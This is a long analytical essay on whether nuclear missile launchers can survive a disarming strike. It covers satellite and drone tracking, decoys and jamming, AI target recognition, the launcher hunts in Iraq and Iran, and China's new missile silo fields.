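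In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars implicitly assume states will operate their launchers badly. He said simple changes in how crews operate could easily make the launchers survivable today, and technical countermeasures could keep them survivable into the near future. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described a later paper by MacDonald that covers netting over roads, decoys and attacks on satellites.

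Ordinary cloth netting hides a launcher from cameras but lets radar through. The radar's wavelength is typically a few centimetres, and a metal mesh with much smaller holes reflects the beam much as a solid sheet would. An attacker can see that a road has a mesh roof, but not which part of the road has a launcher underneath.

Jamming also favours the defender. A satellite's radar signal spreads out and weakens on the way to the ground and again on the way back, while a jammer's signal makes the trip only once. A modest transmitter can therefore drown out the echoes from the area around it. But jamming also reveals that there may be something worth hiding, so the defender would want jammers in many empty places too.

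Attacking the satellites would directly open gaps in coverage. Lalwani thought a state was more likely to do this in a conflict than in peacetime because it would be so provocative. This is the defender's least attractive option on the list, since it could start the war that the launchers are supposed to prevent.

### Does the price still hold?

MacDonald's conclusion rests partly on cost, and radar satellites have become much cheaper. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2007 that a system of 21 large ones would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for twenty years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing around $1 billion.

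The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million and can resolve details of 25 centimetres. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching those 21 satellites in area surveyed would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion to build. Launching, running and replacing them would cost more, and small antennas are worse at detecting slow vehicles. But an attacker with that many satellites would leave far fewer gaps in coverage for launchers to drive through.

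MacDonald's cost estimate is therefore more out of date than his list of countermeasures. Timing launcher movements around satellite passes will probably stop working, perhaps within the life of a state's present launchers. Decoys, metal netting and jamming should remain useful for longer because they don't depend on gaps in coverage.

### The case that launchers are easier to find

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University had reached a more cautious conclusion than MacDonald did. He studied how well the American radar constellation then under discussion could follow China's DF-31 launchers, and found that relatively simple countermeasures cast doubt on whether it could track them persistently. But the United States had so many warheads that he could not guarantee the launchers' survival either, and he thought neither government could be completely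 confident.

Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites. They argue that the United States has other ways to find launchers, and that scholars have underrated these methods since the Cold War. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to threaten mobile missiles. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

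One way to track mobile launchers was to intercept radio signals from their convoys. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and they may all have used radios. Satellites that receive the same signal from different angles can estimate its source, although a comparable naval system could narrow the position only to an area several kilometres across. Codebreaking could work better, because if analysts repeatedly heard a crew report a coded location, and other sensors showed where the crew was each time, they could map its hiding places.

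Another method was to watch launchers from closer range. The Air Force worked on a stealthy high-altitude drone that could follow them from inside Soviet airspace, but dropped it when the Cold War ended. A descendant, the RQ-170, became public in 2009. It had flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green think such drones could follow launchers in countries with weak air defences, and that careful routing might get them into western or even central China. They also mention ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and tags that an agent could hide on a vehicle.

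Drones are a serious problem for any countermeasure that depends on timing, because a crew can look up when a satellite will pass but not where an undetected drone is. Bracken expects the breakthrough to come from frequent, unobtrusive contact with the target through many sources, such as drone video, hacked computers and insiders, rather than from any single sensor. He expects AI to direct the search and combine the results.

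There is less public evidence that these methods worked. The pages on mobile missiles in the National Security Agency's history remain secret. Long and Green claim that American listeners located Soviet missile trains in the 1980s, but they rely partly on a Russian officer who was citing Western press reports. The goal of destroying 50 to 75 percent of the launchers also fell short of a disarming first strike. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any time, but they reject the failed search for Iraqi missiles in 1991 as a guide to finding nuclear launchers.

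Their argument about radios bears most directly on delegation. A crew that stays off the radio could receive orders by landline or courier, but this would tie it to fixed meeting points and slow down every order. Alternatively, its government could authorize the crew in advance to fire on its own judgement. Long and Green consider that dangerous and only partly effective, and they found no evidence that even Pakistan, which faces unusual pressure to do it, had done so. Hiding launchers can therefore push a state towards giving up central control to the officers commanding its launchers. There are less drastic options, such as keeping transmissions very short. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce convincing false traffic. That would be a form of AI adoption that doesn't involve machines making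 launch decisions.

### Can a machine recognise a launcher?

Even if satellites and drones collect enough images, a person or program still has to pick out the launchers. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argued that image recognition would struggle because there are few pictures of mobile launchers to train on and a huge number of commercial trucks. A system trained on such data could not reliably tell the two apart, and better algorithms would not make up for the missing examples.

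Three weeks later, Kallenborn (2019) replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that intelligence agencies can collect their own training images, and that the public can't judge how many they have. He added that analysts can check the software's suggestions against other images, use what they know of an enemy's habits to narrow the search, and send a drone for a closer look. The software would also have to work well enough only once for an attacker to believe that it had found every launcher.

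Kallenborn makes the better argument about data, and progress in AI since 2019 has strengthened it. Current systems need fewer examples of a new object than 2019 systems did, and China parades its launchers in public. But AI's greater general skill doesn't change the fact that the defender chooses what the launcher will look like on the day of an attack. A state can keep its best disguises in storage until a crisis, so that no enemy has a picture of them. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker may therefore never test its software against the full set of countermeasures.

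In a US Air Force experiment made public in 2021, engineers trained image-recognition software on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles from nearly overhead. The software was right about 25 percent of the time, but its output indicated a success rate of 90 percent. Newer software would probably do better on the same test. The false confidence is worrying because it could lead a government to attack when it should not. Most of the defender's launchers would survive, but they would have failed to deter the attack.

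Defenders can also try to cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have found that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Fetter and Sankaran stress that these "adversarial examples" often fool networks with different designs, and that an attacker can construct them without knowing how the target network works, by training a substitute and attacking that. In 2020 researchers defeated thirteen recently proposed defences against adversarial examples. However, nobody has found an attack that works against everything, and most of the experiments altered digital images. Some researchers have fooled image-recognition systems with altered road signs, but a painted pattern does little to a radar image, which depends on a vehicle's shape and materials. A launcher crew would need metal reflectors or radar-absorbent panels, and would have to place them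 without knowing the radar's viewing angle.

It may be simpler to disguise the launcher as something common. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. According to *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), American experience in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo also showed that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods works particularly well for long-range mobile missiles.

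Ordinary traffic can produce false targets even when nobody is trying to deceive. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a recogniser that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. A force of 100 launchers would therefore come with about 10,000 false alarms. If 500 analysts spent a minute on each, as Kallenborn's answer would require, they would need 20 minutes, and by then every moving launcher could be 17 km away. This puts the attacker under pressure to use a second AI system for the checking, which would be faster but would leave most of the targets unconfirmed by a human.

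### What 400 decoys would do

Decoy vehicles are harder for the attacker to rule out than ordinary traffic, because the defender builds them to look like launchers. For example, a state might have 100 launchers and 400 decoys, all on the roads and visible to the attacker. If the attacker's classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the decoys, it produces 95 + 40 = 135 targets and misses 5 launchers.

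Five surviving missiles might be too many for the attacker. The attacker can set the classifier to flag more doubtful cases, but it will also flag more decoys. How many more depends on how the classifier's scores are spread. The table assumes that launcher and decoy scores follow two bell curves of equal width. It also assumes six warheads per target, the earlier table's figure for a launcher on a single road after 20 minutes.

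| Launchers caught | Decoys flagged | Targets | Launchers missed on average | Warheads needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 10% | 135 | 5 | 810 |
| 99% | 27% | 209 | 1 | 1,254 |
| 99.9% | 57% | 326 | 0.1 | 1,956 |
| All | All | 500 | 0 | 3,000 |

Reducing the average number of missed launchers from five to one adds 74 targets. Reducing it from one to 0.1 adds another 117, and there is still nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one launcher escapes. By Kallenborn's count, the United States had a little over 1,750 deployed warheads in 2019, fewer than the third row would require for launchers alone. Real results would be worse for the attacker, since some warheads would fail and some launchers would be under cover, where the classifier could not assess them.

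At the illustrative prices used earlier, $1 million per decoy and $5 million per warhead, the 400 decoys would cost $400 million. In the first row, the attacker uses 240 warheads on them, worth $1.2 billion, which gives a cost-exchange ratio of 3. In the third row, the ratio is about 17. The decoys are therefore worth most against an attacker that insists on near-certainty, which a disarming first strike requires.

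All this depends on the decoys being convincing. If the classifier could identify 99.9 percent of the launchers while flagging only one decoy in a thousand, the attacker would need about 600 warheads and the decoys would make almost no difference. A convincing decoy would have to move like a launcher, return the same radar echo and perhaps travel with its own tanker and security vehicle. It is cheaper to make the real launchers less distinctive, for instance by sending them out with fewer escorts.

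The defender also can't know how good the attacker's classifier is. It can train its own classifier on images of its vehicles, and if that can separate launchers from decoys, the attacker's probably can too. The attacker's may succeed even if the defender's fails, because the attacker may have a better model or a sensor that the defender hasn't thought of.

### Launchers in garrison

None of this protects a launcher parked at its base. The attacker knows where the base is, so it doesn't need to track the launchers, and they are much easier to destroy than a silo. One or two warheads could destroy all the launchers there. If a state with 100 launchers keeps 20 on patrol and 80 in garrison, an attacker has to find only the 20 on patrol.

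States keep launchers at base because patrols wear out vehicles and crews, and because a nuclear weapon on a public road could be stolen or damaged in a crash. In a crisis, they plan to send out the launchers still at base. But according to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime bases. He considers this extraordinarily dangerous, because a rival could think an attack was coming and strike first.

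Satellites far too limited to track launchers across a country may still detect crews preparing to leave a base. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could give an attacker a reason to strike before the launchers get out. The defender can reduce the danger by keeping more launchers on patrol all the time, which takes more money and fuel but no new technology. A government that waits for a crisis to send them out must recognise the danger in time and then be willing to order a move that might itself provoke the attack.

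## Launcher hunts in war: Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

No air force has hunted nuclear launchers in wartime. The closest tests are three campaigns against trucks that carried conventional missiles: the American-led search for Iraq's Scuds in 1991, Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, and the American and Israeli war with Iran that began in February 2026. The attackers improved greatly between the first campaign and the last, but the defenders were still firing missiles near the end of each one.

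### Iraq, 1991

Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel in January 1991. It had about 36 mobile launchers and an unknown number of decoys, some made in East Germany. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a newsletter essay by the pseudonymous Secretary of Defense Rock, retells the hunt from the official American survey of the air war. Coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on Iraq's missile forces, and about 1,000 patrols sent to find launchers attacked other targets instead.

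Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq had. After the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Almost all the reported kills seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that gave off similar heat. Pilots saw Scud launches on 42 occasions but could keep the site in view long enough to attack it on only eight.

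The hunt still had some effect. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the next thirty, a drop the survey attributes to disrupted supply routes and frightened crews. But the launch rate recovered in the last two weeks, and on February 25 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. Stanley (2006), in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, writes that if just one Scud had carried a weapon of mass destruction, nobody would remember the war as a victory.

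According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Long and Green reject this hunt as a guide to nuclear war because the intelligence and the stakes were so different. The history supports them. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, considered the Scuds "militarily irrelevant", and his planners prepared no search for mobile launchers before the war, even though a flight test had shown that their best aircraft had less than an even chance of finding a launcher when given its exact coordinates. A government planning a disarming first strike would prepare more carefully.

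Better preparation doesn't necessarily stop militaries from overcounting what they destroy, though. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour, but its own inspectors later found fewer than twenty wrecked tanks. That is a reason to be careful with the claims about Iran.

### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel had spent years preparing, and its agents had smuggled attack drones into Iran. On June 13, 2025, about 200 fighter jets struck more than 100 targets in the opening attacks, which killed the commander of Iran's missile force and several of his deputies. According to *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a post on the missile analyst's blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, Iran planned to respond to a surprise attack by gathering the force's whole staff in one bunker outside Tehran. Israel bombed the bunker once they were inside.

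Iran kept most of its launchers in "missile cities", tunnel networks deep inside mountains. Israel had no weapon that could destroy the tunnels, so it bombed the entrances, and the launchers inside several bases in western Iran played no further part in the war. Iran had reportedly planned to answer an attack with about 1,000 missiles. It fired no significant salvo for 16 hours, then launched about 200 missiles during the first night, some 40 percent of its total for the war. According to CSIS, the first two waves contained 150 missiles and later ones only tens.

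Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the force. If so, about 240 survived twelve days of attack by an air force that lost no crewed aircraft. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports about 1,500 sorties and 4,300 bombs and missiles in all, though many of these were used against nuclear sites, air defences and headquarters.

Armed drones stayed over the launch areas throughout and hit some launchers just before they could fire. Israeli aircraft also attacked trucks carrying fresh missiles and the machinery Iranian soldiers were using to reopen blocked sites. They hit some worthless targets too, including two F-14 fighters at a Tehran airport that were either dummies or unable to fly. Israel was still finding launchers about to fire in the last hours before the ceasefire on June 24, and Iran launched several more missiles after it took effect.

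Iran would probably have lost more than one third of its launchers if Israel had concentrated on them. Janes, the defence publisher, found it curious at the time that Israel at first left some missile bases alone while it bombed seemingly less important targets. Even so, *Race to the Bottom* (Missile Matters, 2026), by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, describes the campaign as arguably the first in which aircraft hit mobile launchers on a large scale.

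### The hunt at the tunnel entrances

The second campaign was much larger. American and Israeli air forces attacked Iran from February 28, 2026, until a ceasefire nearly 40 days later. They knew where the missile cities were and waited for launchers to come out. To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* describes slow surveillance aircraft circling over some bases, with attacks only when they saw activity. There were also signs that the attackers had left some entrances open so that crews would have to emerge where aircraft were watching.

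The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) explains how long a launcher was exposed. The crew could load the missile and enter its targeting data underground, which took as little as an hour. Outside, they needed about ten minutes to set up and fire from a prepared site, or up to half an hour more on an unfamiliar roadside. Satellites could detect the heat of the launch, which gave away the crew's position. They then had to hide the vehicle, which could be up to 20 metres in length, before an aircraft reached them.

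Iran tried to escape this trap by spreading some launchers around the countryside, in barns and thickets and under bridges. That helped only for a while, because trucks had to resupply each launcher with missiles and could lead an observer to it. The US military also scattered mines on roads leading out of suspected missile bases.

Disguise failed at least some of the time. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* reports on a video in which American forces find and destroy several disguised launchers. But such videos leave out the launchers that American forces missed, so they don't show how often disguise worked. There is also no reliable public count of how many decoys the attackers struck. Some of the evidence in circulation is fake. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that widely shared pictures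 of aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground were AI-generated.

### How many launchers survived

Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers before the war, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. The table applies the main published estimates to that number, although American analysts may have started from a different one. The Israeli claims for March come from *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) and The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) gives both governments' views for April. The May figures come from a leaked CIA assessment, which Secretary of Defense Rock cites from the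 Washington Post, and from *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), a review by FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Estimate | Launchers left, of 470 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First week of March | Israel | 60% destroyed or disabled | 190 |
| March 11–12 | Israel | Two thirds destroyed | 160 |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational | 95–120 |
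| Early April | US intelligence | Half intact | 235 |
| Early May | CIA | 75% remaining | 350 |
| Late May | FDD | Half lost | 235 |

Much of the disagreement is about launchers trapped underground. Israel left them out of its count of survivors, while the American count may have included them. Missile losses were also uncertain. In late March, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported that American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the missiles, and that another third was probably damaged or buried.

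Burying a launcher is nearly as good as destroying it if the war ends within the week, but much less useful if the owner has the time and equipment to dig it out. A week into the ceasefire, *Satellite images reveal Iran restoring its missile cities* (Bar, 2026) described engineering vehicles clearing rubble from a tunnel. The Daily Wire's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding missile bases and infrastructure* gives two more cases from western Iran. Near Kangavar, air strikes had damaged two tunnel entrances by March, and within weeks a paved road led to newly dug ones. North of Kermanshah, crews were reopening collapsed entrances by early June.

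Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz by May, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026). Digging out is therefore a likely reason the CIA's figure for May is higher than the American figure for April, though the estimates may also have used different methods.

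American officials disputed the leaks. The Pentagon's spokesman called the April report "completely wrong", and in May the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate that the later reports were "not accurate" but gave no other number. FDD objected that the New York Times's 70 percent figure combined ballistic and cruise missiles, which could hide heavier losses among the ballistic ones. The objection is reasonable, but even FDD estimates that Iran still has about half its launchers and between half and two thirds of its ballistic missiles.

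In November, American officials put the stockpile at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, compared with an Israeli estimate of up to 2,500 before the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that the officials had low confidence in this range. Some are presumably new, because The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that Iran can build about 50 missiles a month.

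### Fewer launches, but never none

Iran's rate of fire fell faster than its number of launchers did. The United Arab Emirates counted 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days of the war, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days. In March the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that missile attacks on American forces were down 90 percent.

The fall in Iran's firing rate is a poor measure of how many launchers the attackers had destroyed. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran might be saving its launchers by firing less often and relying more on drones. The rate also stopped falling, and in mid-March Iran was firing about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets around the Gulf. Iran didn't stop firing completely at the ceasefire. Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, counted 181 Iranian missiles and drones in roughly the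 first week after it.

Conventional attackers could tolerate this because each missile that got through did limited damage, and a lower rate of fire made the defenders' interceptors more likely to last. But to leave fewer than one of 470 launchers on average, a disarming first strike has to destroy 99.8 percent of them before their crews can fire.

By Israel's count, the attackers eliminated 60 percent of Iran's launchers in the first week of the 2026 war. If they had kept eliminating 60 percent of the remaining launchers every week, they would have needed about seven weeks to get below one. But the total rose only to two thirds in the following week, which meant they had removed just a sixth of the launchers that were left. At that pace, getting below one would have taken roughly another 29 weeks. The easy targets were gone, and the remaining launchers were under rock or operated by crews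 who had learned to be careful.

But a nuclear attacker could probably do more in the first hour than these wars suggest. Most of Iran's launchers began the fighting in or near bases whose locations Israel knew. Conventional bombs could only close the tunnels, and they had to hit a launcher almost directly to destroy it. A nuclear warhead could wreck a tunnel entrance far more thoroughly and destroy any launcher in the open within a few kilometres. An attacker willing to use hundreds of warheads at once would surely have eliminated more than 60 percent of the launchers.

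A nuclear attacker could also use surprise. Michigan Public (2026) reports that before the 2026 attack, Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spots at headquarters. American warplanes sat in southern Israel as a distraction while Israel prepared its own planes at a northern base.

So the wars provide little evidence about how many launchers would survive a nuclear attack on their bases. They provide better evidence about launchers that have already left their bases, which were the ones that kept firing in 1991, 2025 and 2026. A nuclear state that sends its launchers out in a crisis would have many more outside their bases than Iran did.

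### Spies, air superiority and AI

Hoffmann attributes the success against Iran's launchers mainly to prewar intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes, and to the many drones that could fly over Iran almost unopposed. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) likewise argues that the missile cities failed in June 2025 because Iran could not protect launchers from aircraft as they came out.

Given enough years, an attacker could repeat the spying against a nuclear state. Control of the air would be harder to achieve. Drones can wait over a tunnel only if nobody shoots them down, and CSIS doubts that the United States could count on air superiority in a war with China. The attacker also wouldn't have weeks to keep bombing entrances, because the nuclear state could retaliate with whatever survived the first hour.

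The evidence that AI mattered is much weaker. *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?*, published by This is Beirut, cites security experts who think that AI-assisted analysis, together with better satellites and airborne sensors, has greatly shortened the time between detecting a launcher and striking it. That is plausible because software that flags a moving truck would save minutes when the crew needs only ten. But Hoffmann, FPRI and The Irish Times don't mention AI when they explain how the attackers found launchers, and there is no well-documented public case of software finding one that human analysts would have missed. Armed forces have good reason to keep such tools secret, so AI may have contributed more than public sources show.

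Better image analysis might have found more of the launchers hidden in barns or under bridges in this war, but it could not have revealed those inside mountains. Officials told Britzky and colleagues that the ability to go underground was a main reason so many launchers survived. Tunnels are old technology, and Iran built them under sanctions with an economy far smaller than those of its enemies.

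Iran also kept firing after the opening attacks of 2026 killed many of its leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hoffmann infers from the pattern of launches that small units had received authority and approved strike plans in advance, and that they sometimes acted on their own initiative. Long and Green consider it dangerous to give nuclear crews this kind of advance authority, which Iran gave to officers rather than machines. Even in a conventional war, it made the salvos smaller and less coordinated than in 2025, and therefore easier to intercept.

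### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In the same month as Israel's first campaign, Ukraine showed how cheaply an attacker can damage nuclear forces that are not hidden. After 18 months of preparation, its security service smuggled small armed drones into Russia in cargo trucks and launched them at aircraft on the ground. According to CSIS, the drones hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia will struggle to replace. CSIS also cites experts who think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The percentage is so high partly because few of the bombers were in working order.

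The Ukrainians didn't have to search for their targets, which were large, unprotected and parked at known airfields, much like mobile launchers in garrison. The drones were far too small to threaten a missile silo, and Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles. The same attack might have come close to disarming a state that depended on bombers alone.

Defending against a second attack of this kind would not require much technology. CSIS recommends better active and passive defences for America's bombers, which are just as exposed. A hardened shelter would stop a drone of that size, and guards can search trucks parked near an airfield.

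## China's missile silos since 2020

Since March 2020, China has been building about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three northern fields. Its stock of nuclear warheads has grown from about 290 in 2019 to about 620 in 2026. Iran relied on mountains to protect its launchers, but China has put most of its new ones in open desert, where anyone who buys commercial satellite images can count them. Fixed silos are the easiest launchers to find, so it isn't obvious why a state worried about a disarming first strike would build hundreds of them, or how much they help it to retaliate.

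### Three fields in the desert

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most detailed public count. The federation estimates the size of nuclear arsenals from satellite images, official statements and other open sources. The paper lists 120 silos near Yumen in Gansu province, 110 near Hami in Xinjiang and 90 near Yulin, west of Ordos. The silos are about three kilometres apart, too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. The fields cover about 3,000 square kilometres, less than 3 percent of the rectangle over which Carter's shelters would have spread. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons against them.

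China is also building 30 silos in its central and eastern mountains for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile, which will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. It has fielded more mobile launchers, including the DF-31AG, which drives better off road than its predecessor and so gives an attacker more ground to cover. The number of launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile that can reach Guam, has grown from 18 to about 300 since 2018, though most of them probably have conventional missions.

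The table combines launcher counts from Kristensen and colleagues with the warheads listed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which publishes their work. The DF-41 figure assumes three warheads per missile, the most they think it carries.

| Missile | Basing | Launchers | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DF-31B | Three new silo fields | 320 | 150 |
| DF-5, three versions | Silos in mountains | 23 | 71 |
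| DF-31A and DF-31AG | Mobile | 104 | 104 |
| DF-41 | Mobile | 28 | up to 84 |
| DF-26 | Mobile, regional | 300 | 100 |

The remaining warheads, roughly a hundred, are for submarines and bombers.

Satellites can confirm the number of silos fairly well, but every warhead figure is an estimate because China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon put the total in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues can match that from the forces they can see only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, so their own total depends partly on the Pentagon's. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports a similar SIPRI estimate of 620, but Kristensen and Korda help prepare SIPRI's figures, so this is not an independent check.

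Forecasts of China's arsenal call for even more caution. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reports that production has slowed, and since 2023 it has omitted an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon put the 2020 total in the low 200s.

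### How many silos hold missiles

In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos with DF-31-class missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. The estimate therefore lacks public confirmation, though the Pentagon has better satellites and other sources and could still be right. Construction continues at all three fields, and they may be some years from full operation. The Pentagon also counts 550 Chinese ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles for them.

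A missile in a silo may also lack a warhead. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its launchers, many of them in a central depot in the Qinling mountains. Underground sites at Yumen and Hami could hold warheads closer to the silos. But Xi Jinping has purged senior officers of the Rocket Force, which operates the missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would give the force warheads in normal times.

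For a while, some of the silos may not have worked. According to American intelligence reports from early 2024, corruption had left silos with lids that would not open properly. In April and May of that year, more than 30 silos at Yumen had covers over them, probably because workers were repairing or replacing the lids. By December 2024, China had launched several ICBMs in quick succession in a test, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that nobody had reported this test before.

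Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, used satellite images to show that China is also building a sprawling web of military sites in the desert near the silos. If mobile launchers use the launch pads there, an attacker will have to watch the ground around the silos as well.

### A force built against a new enemy

Xi has never publicly explained the expansion. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) attributes it mainly to fear that China's forces would not both survive an American attack and then get through American missile defences.

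Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders considered the force sufficient, stopped expanding it and stopped producing fissile material. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.

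The best support for this view is a prediction made before the new silos were discovered. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that advances in American capabilities could press China either to expand its force so that it would survive or to adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since expanded its force, and the Pentagon believes it is working on such a posture.

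China also had reasons to be afraid. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe how American officials would not say whether they accepted that China could retaliate against the United States, which led Chinese experts to conclude that something must be seriously wrong in the relationship. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, adds that American scholars' debates about disarming an enemy and official interest in damage limitation strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Washington rejects that description and regards limiting damage to its own cities as a sensible aim for a country with superior forces.

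The Chinese government came close to giving this explanation in a November 2025 white paper. It accused the United States of strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and listed survivability among the things China was improving in response. But it didn't mention the silos there, and it maintained that China keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires.

Fixed silos are an odd choice for a state that wants its missiles to survive. Researchers announced the first field in 2021. *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?* quotes the former military instructor Song Zhongping, who wrongly dismissed the report of construction as unreliable. He told the South China Morning Post that China had already discarded silos because they were slow and costly to build, and now used mobile launchers. His objection to silos is still a good one.

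### Status and leverage

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the expansion has mainly political causes, and in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) he gives four reasons to doubt that American weapons caused it.

Gradual improvements in American forces do not easily explain why China would build three silo fields at once in 2020. China had not rushed to expand its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 or after George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Zhang's account can explain the timing, since the United States was not yet China's main adversary on either occasion.

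Zhao also points out that silos are a poor way to defeat missile defences. Manoeuvring missiles, better decoys or launches from unexpected directions would cost less, and Russia chose exotic new delivery systems over many silos. The argument is convincing for missile defence, but Zhao concedes that many silos may help against a disarming strike, which is the other half of the survivability explanation.

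The remaining two arguments concern how China behaved. The first is that shortly before the silos came to light, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible, and in private many still don't understand the military case for the expansion. This is strong evidence that the decision came from the very top, but weaker evidence of the reason for it, because Xi could have had a military motive without consulting them. The second is that Beijing denied the expansion when it could have blamed Washington for it, and state media suggested that the silos were windmills. The white paper has since weakened this second argument, though it came four years late.

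Zhao's positive evidence comes from Xi's statements. According to a professor at the Rocket Force's command college, Xi told missile officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in "political, diplomatic, and military struggles", in that order. In 2016 Xi called them a pillar of China's status as a great power. In March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, Xi ordered the armed forces to accelerate work on strategic deterrence. The five-year plan had not used the word "accelerate". Xi has also praised Russia for putting nuclear weapons first even when its economy was declining. Zhao infers that Xi expects a larger arsenal to make the United States more cautious and more willing to accept China's rise.

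Silos make more sense if China's aim was partly to impress Washington, because China can build them quickly and American intelligence is certain to see them, even while Chinese diplomats deny that they exist. Zhao's explanation therefore accounts better for why China hurried and chose silos, and Zhang's for why it enlarged the force at all. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who expects growing American hostility has reason to want both survivable missiles and a more impressive arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues likewise attribute the silos to a combination of motives, including a wish for a better balance between fixed and mobile missiles.

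### Parity and coercion

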